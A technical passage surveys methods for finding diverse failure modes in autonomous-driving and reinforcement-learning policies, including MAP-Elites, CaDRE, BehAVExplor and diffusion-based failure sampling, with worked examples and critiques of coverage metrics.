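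The experiment supports using separate targets on the highway, but it doesn't show whether the language model was needed. A better test would compare AED with three handwritten rewards, one for each crash type. Another baseline, VDARS with earlier crash types excluded, would show whether a tester needs to name the targets in advance.

### Crashes that nobody listed

Targeting named crash types can't reveal a type that nobody listed. If the tested car sometimes drifts off an empty road, an adversary rewarded for rear-end crashes gets no reward for exposing that. AED's filter makes this worse by treating crashes of other types as examples of what to avoid, so the adversary could find a new weakness and then learn to stop exposing it.

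Liu, Mu and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier adversaries that were rewarded for direct collisions: the tester can predict the kind of crash in advance, so finding it adds little knowledge. Their own reward specifies no crash type, and a single trained adversary found two types on the highway. In one, the adversarial cars drove ahead of and beside the tested car, which tried to overtake between them. In the other, they blocked the next lane, and the tested car failed to slow for the vehicle ahead. The starting positions determined which crash occurred.

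A longer list would help, but it would require more training. With six candidate rewards and one final run per type, 20 types would need 140 runs, or 1.4 billion steps. Some of those runs would target crashes that the tested driving policy never has.

Qiu and colleagues prefer named types because, they argue, general measures of diversity often separate crashes in ways that people can't interpret or relate to regulations. A named type comes with a description and a rule for deciding who was at fault. An engineer can act on a high rate of rear-end crashes more easily than on a large distance between two paths.

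The argument about readability is stronger than the one about responsibility, because VDARS already discourages aggressive driving without specifying any crash types. Xiao and colleagues trained an adversary to cause crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. When they tested two other driving policies without retraining the adversary, the tested car was still responsible in 87.8 and 86.0 percent of cases, according to their model of a careful driver.

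A tester can keep the named targets and add one adversary that is rewarded only for valid crashes outside the list. The tester can also let the failure types emerge from the search. Seyam and colleagues found that optimising a single attack tended to produce the same failure repeatedly, so they spread their attacks over a grid of approach angles and contact times. They did not specify types such as cut-ins or head-on approaches, and the resulting mix differed between the two planners they attacked.

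## Keeping an archive of different failures

Seyam and colleagues used a grid to choose their attacks in advance, but a grid can also organise the results of a search. The search program assigns each failure to a cell based on its features, keeps the best one in each cell, and makes its next attempts by altering the failures it has stored.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, is the oldest method of this kind. It scores each run by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in descriptor space, then alters the highest-scoring runs to produce new ones. It uses no grid and does not reward crashing.

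This score can reward a duplicate, like the average distance to the whole archive, but only until the archive holds enough copies. Suppose the archive holds runs at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the program averages the distances to the three nearest runs. A repeat of the run at 10 scores 5.7, more than the 4.3 for a new run at 6. The score for repeating it falls with each stored copy and reaches zero once there are three.

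A test often ends in a plain pass or fail, with no sign of how close a pass came to failing. This leaves little except novelty to guide a search for failures. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) included novelty search in its experiments for this reason. Because novelty search ignores failure, it also rewards harmless variety, as DIAYN does.

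### MAP-Elites on a grid of six cells

Quality-diversity search adds a measure of quality. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), divides descriptor space into cells and stores only the elite, the best solution found for each cell.

Take a grid with three directions of impact (front, side and rear) and two times of impact (early and late). Let quality be the speed of the impact. The archive starts with one crash, a late frontal impact at 6 metres per second, and the search then produces three more:

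| New crash | Already in that cell | Result | Cells filled | Sum of qualities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side, early, 3 m/s | Nothing | Inserted | 2 of 6 | 9 |
| Front, late, 9 m/s | 6 m/s | Replaces the old crash | 2 of 6 | 12 |
| Front, late, 8 m/s | 9 m/s | Rejected | 2 of 6 | 12 |

The rejected crash is far more severe than the side impact, but it is compared only with other late frontal crashes. A search for the most severe crash overall would have dropped the side impact.

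The archive's coverage is the share of cells filled, here 33 percent. Its quality-diversity score is the sum of the qualities, here 12. Four cells, each with a mild crash at 3 metres per second, would also score 12, so readers need to consider the coverage alongside the score.

MAP-Elites fills its first cells with random solutions. After that, it picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly, runs the result and files it. A mild side impact is worth keeping partly because a small change to it may produce the first rear impact.

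Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, illustrate what the grid adds. They tested a robot arm that helps a person with a joystick to reach one of two bottles. The worst possible run is easy to find but uninformative, because the person simply pushes the joystick the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead searched for the slowest run at each combination of bottle spacing and joystick error. If one bottle stood behind the other, the arm could fail to reach the intended bottle even with a nearly perfect user. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm.

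### How CMA-ME decides where to look

MAP-Elites makes its random changes without regard to which directions have worked. CMA-ME learns from earlier attempts using a method from CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws a batch of candidates from a bell curve in many dimensions. CMA-ES ranks the candidates, then shifts and stretches the curve towards the best of them. Used alone, CMA-ES converges on one solution.

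CMA-ME changes the ranking. As Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, explains, it ranks each candidate by how much it would improve the archive:

improvement = quality of the candidate − quality of the solution already in its cell,

where an empty cell counts as zero. The three crashes in the table have improvements of 3, 3 and −1. Once a region is full of good solutions, new candidates there improve nothing, and the curve moves towards regions where they do.

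This reward also changes during the search, which is a problem for a neural-network adversary. The changes do less harm here because CMA-ME ranks only the latest batch and can restart from elsewhere when it stops making progress.

### CaDRE

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to driving in *CaDRE*, to their knowledge for the first time. They started from three 15-second recordings of real traffic in the nuPlan dataset: a turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. In each scene, they searched for ways to change the paths of the five vehicles that stayed closest to the tested car, changing one vehicle's path at a time.

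The program first works out the acceleration and steering that would reproduce the recorded path. At every time step, it then changes the acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared and the steering by at most 22.5 degrees, and recalculates the path.

Those limits are meant to keep the scenarios realistic, but the steering limit is loose. At 20 metres per second, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles that steered at 22.5 degrees would need a sideways acceleration of about six times gravity. Real tyres would slide well before that, but CaDRE's simple vehicle model leaves out grip. It also leaves out lanes and barriers, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

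The quality of a run depends on how it ends:

- 1 if the altered vehicle hits the tested car
- 0 if it hits any other vehicle
- e^(−d) otherwise, where d is the smallest distance in metres between it and the tested car

Three descriptors determine the cell: the average size of the steering change before impact, the time of impact as a share of the run, and the angle of impact as seen from the tested car. If there is no collision, the program uses the moment when the two vehicles were closest. The grid has 4,000 cells (10 × 20 × 20).

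No run can score more than 1, so later runs never replace the first collision in a cell. The finished archive therefore shows where collisions are possible, but the collision in each cell isn't necessarily the worst or most plausible of its kind.

Huang and colleagues also changed the restart rule so that, when a batch improves nothing, the search is more likely to restart from an elite with many empty neighbouring cells. The probability of choosing an elite is proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the share of its neighbouring cells that are empty and τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.2, an elite with 80 percent of its neighbours empty is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with 20 percent empty.

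The benefit varied with the temperature and the vehicle. Huang and colleagues tried two temperatures on the five vehicles in the lane-change scene. The better one raised the total score by 33 percent for the hardest vehicle and by about 7 percent on average. With the other, two vehicles did worse by 10 and 11 percent, and the average didn't change.

### The comparison with five other methods

Each entry in this table gives the coverage, the mean quality of the filled cells and the quality-diversity score, averaged over the five vehicles:

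| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 14.0%, 0.50, 285 | 16.2%, 0.31, 209 | 18.8%, 0.38, 320 |
| GOOSE | 27.9%, 0.37, 429 | 25.7%, 0.39, 443 | 14.1%, 0.49, 325 |
| CMA-ES | 18.2%, 0.67, 489 | 16.3%, 0.54, 347 | 22.8%, 0.45, 502 |
| REINFORCE | 21.0%, 0.65, 551 | 24.3%, 0.49, 472 | 28.6%, 0.64, 731 |
| Stein variational policy gradient | 21.9%, 0.61, 553 | 26.5%, 0.41, 437 | 29.0%, 0.58, 665 |
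| CaDRE | 56.5%, 0.83, 1,884 | 54.1%, 0.63, 1,375 | 54.2%, 0.79, 1,699 |

GOOSE uses reinforcement learning to adjust the control points of a smooth path. Huang and colleagues ran REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with 36 policies at once. Stein variational policy gradient adds a term that pushes the policies apart, which raised coverage by only 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The small gain fits the worry that policies with different weights can still behave alike.

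In every scene, CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the method with the second-highest coverage, with gains of 103, 104 and 87 percent. Huang and colleagues report larger gains of 158, 123 and 90 percent because they compare CaDRE with the method that had the second-highest total score.

Random search does badly because of what Fontaine and Nikolaidis call behaviour space distortion. Suppose a run has 100 steps before impact, and random search draws each steering change evenly from −22.5 to 22.5 degrees. The large and small changes average out, so the average size nearly always falls between 10 and 12.5 degrees. If the grid's ten steering bands cover the whole range from 0 to 22.5 degrees, nearly all the runs will land in the same two bands. This roughly matches random search's coverage of 14 to 19 percent.

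### Reading archive coverage

CaDRE filled 54 percent of the grid, and some of the empty cells are probably impossible to fill. In the turn across traffic, for instance, no other vehicle starts near the front of the tested car, so an early frontal collision is extremely hard to produce. Coverage can rank methods on the same grid, but nobody knows how many of the 4,000 cells are reachable, so we can't infer much from 54 percent alone about how complete the search was.

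A filled cell doesn't always hold a crash either. The centres of two cars that haven't touched are usually at least 2 metres apart, and a near miss at that distance has a quality of 0.14. If Huang and colleagues measured distance between centres, the mean quality of 0.83 in the turn across traffic implies that 80 to 83 percent of its filled cells hold collisions. The same calculation gives only 57 to 63 percent for the lane change.

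The number of different causes may be far smaller still. The simple driving policy tested in these experiments follows the car's recorded path unless another vehicle comes within 5 metres and within 45 degrees of straight ahead, in which case it brakes hard and steers away. It doesn't react to anything to the side or behind, which is about three quarters of the grid's angles, so one missing rule could account for well over a thousand filled cells.

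Even the front of the car is poorly protected, because at the rule's braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 5 metres only from about 30 kilometres an hour or less. CaDRE could test a better policy unchanged, since it needs only the results of each run. But its coverage would probably be lower, and these experiments don't show by how much.

High coverage also does not rule out a severe failure in the remaining cells, because even a single uncovered cell may be the worst one. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves this for an archive of attacks on models that grade the reasoning of language models, but the argument applies to any grid. The paper illustrates it on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest of which was 1. The search found and removed weaknesses one cell at a time. As coverage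 rose from 55 to 82 percent, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95, and at 96 percent coverage it was still 0.62.

Limiting the worst case also requires assuming that severity changes gradually from one run to a similar one. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every possible run lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested run has a severity above ε, then no possible run can have a severity above ε + L × r. This assumption fits driving poorly, because moving a car half a metre can turn a clean pass into a crash.

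The comparison is also somewhat circular. CaDRE searches for runs that fill this grid and the other five methods don't, so counting filled cells favours CaDRE. The count is a fair test of whether the search works, but it takes a comparison on features the search did not optimise to show whether the failures are more varied in a way that matters to an engineer.

### Checks with other measures of variety

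Mazouni and colleagues made such a comparison. They tested trained policies that land a spacecraft, walk on two legs and drive a taxi around a grid of squares. Each method had 5,000 runs, and the researchers repeated everything with ten seeds. For MAP-Elites, a run had high quality if the tested policy earned little reward. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer made for testing such policies. These are the numbers of failures found, relative to random testing:

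| Method | Spacecraft | Walker | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites | Up to 206% more | 30% more | Up to 12% more |
| Novelty search | Up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | About the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

The results for variety were less impressive. The spacecraft was the only case in which MAP-Elites and novelty search filled clearly more cells with failures, by 189 and 138 percent respectively.

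The grid in that study described where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. But Mazouni and colleagues also measured how spread out the final positions of the failed landings were, and on that measure the two methods did up to 30 percent worse than random testing. They attribute this to the spacecraft touching down in many different places and then sliding into the same edge of the terrain, so an archive with twice as many filled cells may have contained only one kind of crash.

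The choice of descriptor also affected how many failures each method found. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of features for the walker. Depending on the pair, novelty search found anywhere from about 90 percent more failures than random testing to 20 percent fewer. MAP-Elites found more than random testing with all four pairs, so it is the safer choice for a tester who is unsure which descriptor to use.

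*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) tested Apollo, a full driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, using a fuzzer of the same name that changes the routes and speeds of other vehicles. The fuzzer describes each run by what the tested car did rather than what the other vehicles did to it. People judged how varied the failures were.

The program cuts the tested car's motion into overlapping one-second windows, summarises each window with statistics such as mean speed, and sorts the windows into ten groups. A run becomes a sequence of group numbers. To compare two sequences, the program counts the positions where they differ, adds any difference in length, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. For example, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 differ in three of five positions, so their distance is 0.6. The threshold for new behaviour is 0.4, so the two runs count as different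 even though the car does the same things in the same order, only one window later in the first run.

BehAVExplor puts runs that end in a failure into a separate list. It adds any other run to the pool for further changes if the behaviour is new or the run came closer to a failure than the one it was made from. It returns more often to runs whose altered versions have failed, and makes larger changes to unpromising runs.

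Cheng and colleagues ran each method for 12 hours on four driving tasks, five times each, then sorted the failures by hand according to what the car did and why. BehAVExplor found 16 kinds of failure, compared with 12 for the best earlier method and 10 for random testing. In one, Apollo treated a slow-moving vehicle as stationary and drove into it. In another, it did not detect that a turning bus had swung into the next lane. Of the 16 kinds, eight are collisions, four are illegal line crossings, and four are failures to reach the destination.

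The most useful result came from switching off the search for new behaviour. These are the averages for the left turn:

| Method | Failures | Kinds of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 34.4 | 4.8 |
| BehAVExplor without the search for new behaviour | 87.8 | 4.6 |
| BehAVExplor | 78.0 | 8.0 |

The same pattern held in all four tasks. Without the search for new behaviour, the program found many more failures than random testing but slightly fewer kinds. Adding the search somewhat reduced the number of failures but increased the number of kinds. This is better evidence than a count of filled cells because the final sorting didn't use the program's own groups, though it was done by the researchers themselves.

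*The Pursuit of Diversity* describes INDAGO-Nexus, a search method that treats likelihood of failure and diversity as separate objectives. A small neural network, trained on records of the tested policy's own training, predicts whether the policy will fail in a given scenario. The search evolves scenarios using that prediction and their distance from those already chosen, and runs only the final selection in the simulator. The researchers then measure variety separately from the search, grouping the failures by the path the agent took.

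The 83 percent gain for the self-driving car reflects a median of 5.5 groups instead of 3, over 50 repetitions. The results varied a lot, with the middle half of the repetitions spanning six groups. The task was also much simpler than driving in traffic, since the car only had to stay on a track and the scenarios differed only in the track's shape.

The results are clearer for parking, where INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than the earlier version (10 instead of 14.5), but they fell into more groups (7 instead of 5). For a simulated humanoid that had to walk without falling, both versions found a single group of failures.

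At the end of each search, INDAGO-Nexus can pick either the scenario most likely to fail or one that balances likelihood of failure against diversity. Balancing gave 7 groups instead of 3 or 4 for parking, but 5 or 5.5 instead of 6 for the self-driving car.

### Archives of trained adversaries

CaDRE stores paths, which the altered vehicles follow whatever the tested car does. A stored collision, like any replayed crash, can therefore disappear just because the tested car brakes earlier. Storing a trained adversarial policy in each cell instead would be useful, because the adversary could adjust to the change.

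That is harder than storing paths, because an adversary's neural network may have many thousands of weights, and random changes to so many numbers seldom help. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the random changes with ordinary policy-gradient training. It trains a small group of policies together, and each policy's reward depends on what the others do. When the policies worked from images, they performed about as well as normally trained ones and were much more varied. The experiments covered standard control tasks and language models, but not driving adversaries, which would need a reward for making another policy fail.

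Randomness creates a second difficulty, because the same adversary can cause different crashes in different runs. If an adversary hits the tested car from the side (90 degrees) in half its runs and from behind (180 degrees) in the other half, its average angle of impact is 135 degrees, and filing it by that average would place it under a crash it never causes. If the program judges it on a single run instead, an adversary that causes one lucky crash can keep its cell indefinitely. Mazouni and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all randomness from their simulators. A tester with a random adversary could file it under its most common valid crash and rerun the elites from time to time.

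*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) handles randomness by storing how often each environment makes the tested policy fail. The policies it tests control robots using camera images and written instructions. The grid comes from the policy's internal representation of what it is doing, so nobody has to choose features such as impact angle. This could separate failures that look alike from outside but arise differently inside the policy. However, the cells have no obvious meaning, and the tester needs access to the policy's internals.

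*From Particles to Perils* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a search that pushes driving scenarios apart, using the same mathematics as Stein variational policy gradient. It measures variety partly by the share of the map's starting points that other road users occupied near the tested car in runs that ended in a violation. This measure can overstate the variety of failures, because the same crash at a second junction raises it.

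Some researchers let both sides evolve. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) builds an archive of strategies for one player, picks some of them as opponents, then builds an archive for the other player. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary coverage can be misleading in this setting. For example, in a game of cat and mouse, a single cat strategy can fill many cells if the mice are varied enough.

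Anne and colleagues get better results by playing the strategies against each other and describing each one by which opponents it does well or badly against. A tester with several versions of the same driving software could similarly describe each adversary by which versions it defeats. If one adversary defeats only the older versions and another defeats every version, the two are probably exploiting different weaknesses, even if their crashes fall in the same cell.

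## Learning to sample from all failures at once

An archive keeps one crash per cell, however unlikely that crash is on a real road. A sampler is instead meant to produce failures in proportion to their probability in ordinary driving. If it works, a large enough sample contains every failure mode, with the common ones appearing most often.

### The failure distribution

Write τ for one complete run and p(τ) for its probability under a model of ordinary driving. The failure distribution is

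f(τ) = p(τ) / P(failure) if the run fails, and 0 if it does not,

where P(failure) is the total probability of all the runs that fail. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a scene can end in only four ways: safely (97 percent), in crash A (2 percent), in crash B (0.9 percent) or in crash C (0.1 percent). Failures make up 3 percent of outcomes, so the failure distribution is 66.7 percent A, 30 percent B and 3.3 percent C. A search for the most likely failure returns only A, while a good sampler returns all three in those proportions.

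In a small scene, a program can come close to calculating this distribution. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tested a car turning left at a T-junction. The adversary could make the other cars speed up, slow down, switch their turn signals or change their minds about turning. The program works backwards from crashes to estimate v(s), the chance that a run now in state s will end in failure. It then changes the probability of each action x to

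p(x | s) × v(next state) / v(s).

Suppose the other car normally keeps its speed 99 percent of the time and speeds up 1 percent of the time. The chance of a crash is 0.1 percent if it keeps its speed and 20 percent if it speeds up. Multiplying each action's normal probability by its chance of a crash, then rescaling so the results add up to 100 percent, gives new probabilities of 33 percent for keeping its speed and 67 percent for speeding up. With exact values of v, every run that could fail would fail, and the runs would follow the failure distribution.

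The failure rate rose from 0.8 to 16.7 percent with one other car and from 0.11 to 22.2 percent with four. In one of these crashes, a car signalled a turn but drove straight, and the tested car pulled out in front of it. The rates are well below 100 percent, probably because the estimates of v are rough. Each car has 900 possible states in the program's simplified road, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. For the five-car scene, the researchers combined estimates for pairs of cars and let only one adversarial car act at each step, which rules out crashes that need two cars to act adversarially at once.

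The result also depends on the assumed probabilities. The researchers had no traffic data to base these on and gave hard braking a probability of 0.001 per step. If the true probability were ten times higher, a crash that needs three such actions would be about 1,000 times as likely as the model implies.

### Models with several peaks

A sampler for larger scenes needs a model that can represent several separate kinds of failure. A Gaussian mixture does this by adding several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. To draw a sample, the program picks a curve according to the weights and draws from it. The tester has to choose the number of curves, and two of them can fit the same peak.

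A normalising flow draws samples from a bell curve and passes each one through a reversible function, which stretches and bends the curve into a new shape. Because the function is reversible, the program can calculate the probability of any output. But a smooth reversible function can't split a connected region in two, so a flow tends to leave a thin bridge of samples between separate peaks.

A diffusion model uses a neural network trained to remove noise. During training, a program adds a little random noise to an example at each of many steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. To produce something new, the program starts from fresh noise and runs the steps in reverse. Different starting noise can lead to different peaks of the distribution, and nobody has to specify how many peaks there are.

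Fitting any of these models to a fair sample of failures penalises it for leaving some out, but the tester needs the fitted model to find those failures. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

One way around it is to take a random walk through the failures instead of training a model. The program makes a small change to a run, then accepts or rejects it so that, over time, the walk visits each failure in proportion to its probability. The walk can get stuck in one failure mode, because the runs between modes are safe and are given a probability of zero. Delecki and colleagues (2023) smoothed the boundary between safe and failing runs and used 20 walks from different starting points to test a car at a crosswalk. Using more walks makes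 it more likely that at least one reaches each mode, but it can distort the proportions. If ten walks stay in each of two modes, the sample is split evenly even if one mode is far more probable. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change to a disturbance alters the run, which many simulators can't do.

### Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, a method that approaches the failures in stages. It needs only a simulator and a robustness score, which measures how far each run was from failing.

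1. Draw 10,000 sets of disturbances from their ordinary distribution, simulate each one and record its robustness.
2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of the runs meet, such as the half closest to failure.
3. Train a diffusion model on the disturbances, with the robustness of each as an extra input.
4. Ask the model for 10,000 new sets, each with a robustness chosen at random between the threshold and failure.
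5. Simulate these, measure their true robustness and tighten the threshold to match the new batch.
6. Add the new sets to the store, retrain the model on the stored sets that meet the threshold, and return to step 4.

With a share of one half, the process stops once at least half of a batch fails. The random requests in step 4 matter because, early on, the model has been trained on few examples near failure and would produce poor ones if every request were for a crash.

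The toy problem in the paper has two disturbances, x₀ and x₁, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run fails if x₁ is at least 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3. This gives two equally likely failure regions, in the top left and top right corners of a graph of x₁ against x₀.

A draw from this bell curve exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. The probability of landing in one corner is 0.00135², so the total for both is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. The paper's table lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times too high. The first version, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the later figure is almost certainly a misprint.

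The first 10,000 draws will therefore almost never include a failure. Robustness here is 3 minus the smaller of |x₀| and x₁, so the half of the draws closest to failure are those with x₁ above zero. Keeping these draws retains the whole upper half of the graph, including the areas leading to both corners. About ten draws will already have both |x₀| and x₁ above 2, roughly five on each side, so the model has training examples in both directions. The model needed about four rounds to finish, or eight without robustness as an input.

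After the first batch, the algorithm does not correct the stored samples for their ordinary probability. If the model starts to oversample one region, its own output can reinforce that bias. The algorithm therefore does not guarantee a close match to the failure distribution, and the match has to be checked by experiment.

### Density and coverage

To check the match, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 reference failures for each problem and compared them with 1,000 failures from each method. They used two scores from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Each reference failure gets a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its k-th nearest fellow reference failure, with k = 5 in this study. Then:

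density = (total number of times a generated failure lies in a neighbourhood) / (k × number of generated failures)

coverage = (number of neighbourhoods that contain a generated failure) / (number of reference failures)

Suppose a single number describes each failure, k is 1, and the reference failures are at 0, 1, 10 and 12. Their neighbourhoods run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 8 to 12 and 10 to 14. Here are the scores for two generators:

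| Generated failures | Density | Coverage of the reference failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 11, 30 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The collapsed generator has the higher density because all its failures lie where two neighbourhoods overlap. Density measures how typical the generated failures are, so only coverage shows that half of the failures are missing.

Even a perfect generator would have a coverage of only about 0.97 in this study. With equal numbers of reference and generated failures, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the five failures nearest to a given reference failure all come from the reference set, which leaves no generated failures in its neighbourhood.

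Neither density nor coverage is fully reliable. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports large errors in density with samples of 10,000 or fewer, and describes a test in which coverage stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated samples changed considerably. Small differences in either score are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

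### Results at a driving intersection

In the driving test, a car crosses an intersection while another turns into its lane. A rule-based policy adjusts the tested car's speed according to the time left before a collision. The disturbances are errors in the tested car's measurements of the other car's position and velocity. Each of the 24 steps has four errors, so each run has 96 dimensions. The other car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, and nothing steers it towards a crash. DiFS therefore acts as an adversary here only by tampering with perception, as Warner and colleagues' truck adversary did.

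Each method had 100,000 simulated runs, repeated with five seeds. The Gaussian mixture had two components, which training repeatedly refitted to the runs closest to failure.

| Method | Density | Coverage of the reference failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiFS | 0.907 | 0.879 | 56.8% |
| Two-part Gaussian mixture | 0.746 | 0.064 | 87.7% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.367 | 0.049 | 85.1% |

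Adaptive stress testing and the mixture produced failures more often than DiFS, but they reached only 49 and 64 of the 1,000 reference failures, while DiFS reached 879. Adaptive stress testing searches for one likely failure, so its low score is unsurprising. The mixture is the fairer comparison because it is designed to match the failure distribution.

DiFS also needs about a fiftieth as many runs as ordinary simulation to find 1,000 failures. Ordinary runs fail about once in 5,000, so 1,000 failures take about 5 million runs. DiFS needs 100,000 runs for training and about 1,800 more.

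But the intersection may contain only one failure mode. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the disturbances and found them in only two of their problems, a pendulum that can fall left or right and a simulated lunar lander. The large gap in coverage at the intersection may therefore reflect how much of one broad cluster each method reached.

The pendulum is better evidence about missed modes. There DiFS had a coverage of 0.90 and the mixture 0.47, which is about what a method would get if it found only one of two equal modes. On the toy problem, DiFS scored 0.98 and adaptive stress testing 0.11, so the latter missed most of even one corner. (Another table in the same paper gives DiFS 0.84 on the toy problem, with the other scores unchanged, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

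### Different starting positions

DiFS learns the failures from one fixed start. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds as an extra input, so that a single model could cover many starts. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other car could arrive:

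| Other car arrives from | Ordinary failure rate | Failure rate with the sampler | Coverage of the reference failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 0.78 |

A Gaussian model found no failures from the south and had lower coverage than the diffusion model from every other direction. From the north it found failures more often than the diffusion model, in 1.3 percent of runs, but its coverage was only 0.48. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off, since a sampler that tries less certain kinds of failure will have more runs that end without one.

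Most of the failure rates are far below the 57 percent DiFS reached. This is probably because the other car's behaviour and the tested car's destination now vary at random, so sensor errors that cause a crash in one run may be harmless in the next.

The western result is the most worrying for a tester, because over half the reference failures had no generated failure nearby. Wang and colleagues could detect this only because they had spent three weeks collecting reference failures on a computer cluster. Collecting 1,028 failures from the south took 707 million ordinary runs. Without such a reference set, a tester has no direct way to calculate the coverage, but a tester who could collect one for every scene would have much less need of a sampler.

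### Failures that a sampler leaves out

A diffusion model can represent many peaks, but it learns only from runs that the search has tried. In the toy problem, the threshold steers the search towards both corners. If there were also a third, small failure region in the lower half of the graph, and the robustness score gave no credit for approaching it, the first threshold would discard nearly every draw around it. Later models would learn to avoid that area, and the search would still finish normally with a high failure rate.

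The same can happen in driving if robustness is the distance between two cars. Like the distance term in adaptive stress testing, it doesn't reward getting closer to a crash with a third car.

Even a perfect sampler would seldom produce rare failure modes. If a mode accounts for 1 in 1,000 failures, a tester needs about 3,000 failures for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At DiFS's failure rate of 57 percent, that takes about 5,300 runs. Missing the mode would also barely change the coverage score. A set of 1,000 reference failures has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of the mode, and if it contains exactly one, missing it lowers the coverage by only 0.001.

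Weighting failures by probability is right for estimating how often a car will crash. For listing its faults, I would rather have ten examples of each failure mode than 9,990 of one and ten of another. A tester can get closer to an even balance by grouping the samples and drawing equally from each group, but that only rebalances the modes already found. An archive search that starts from the sampled failures is a better way to look for new modes.

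### Generators of varied traffic

Other researchers train generators to produce dangerous traffic, often from recordings of real driving. These generators do steer vehicles, but they don't necessarily sample the failures of a particular driving policy.

An early example is *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020), which trained a normalising flow and gave riskier scenarios more weight. It also moved the sampling region as the flow learned, so that training would reach every group of risky scenarios sooner.

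*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary scenes. One network compresses each scene into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into traffic. A second network learns to move the numbers for an ordinary scene towards those of a dangerous one. Stopping this move partway gives a milder version of the dangerous scene.

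The generator produced near misses, with less than three seconds to a collision, in 45.8 percent of test scenes, compared with 22.9 percent for the first network alone. The test used about 100 scenes, so the difference is about 23 near misses. Gong and colleagues trained the generator on only about 500 real dangerous scenes and around 10,000 simulated ones, and every simulated scene was a cut-in or hard braking. They don't report how many kinds of danger the generator produces, and it had few training examples of other kinds.

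Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, make their samples more varied by generating several at once and pushing them apart. They use a determinantal point process, a formula that gives a set of samples a higher score when its members are less alike. For two samples with a similarity of s, the score is

(1 − s²) / (4 − s²).

Unrelated samples (s = 0) score 0.25, similar ones (s = 0.9) about 0.06 and identical ones 0. While the diffusion model removes noise, the program shifts the samples in the direction that raises this score. It also gives unrealistic samples less weight, so that strangeness alone doesn't produce a high score.

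For the crash test, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one chosen vehicle towards a car controlled by a separate planner, using the guidance method from Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues' *Safe-Sim*. With the diversity step, the variance of the relative speed at impact rose from 1.27 to 4.58, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 1.1 and 2.1 metres per second. The angle and point of impact also became more varied, and the share of runs with the intended collision rose from 34.6 to 41.8 percent.

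However, a wider spread does not necessarily mean more kinds of crash. Five rear-end crashes at relative speeds of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres per second have a speed variance of 8, although all five may come from the same late braking. A rear-end crash, a side impact and a head-on crash, all at 6 metres per second, have a speed variance of zero.

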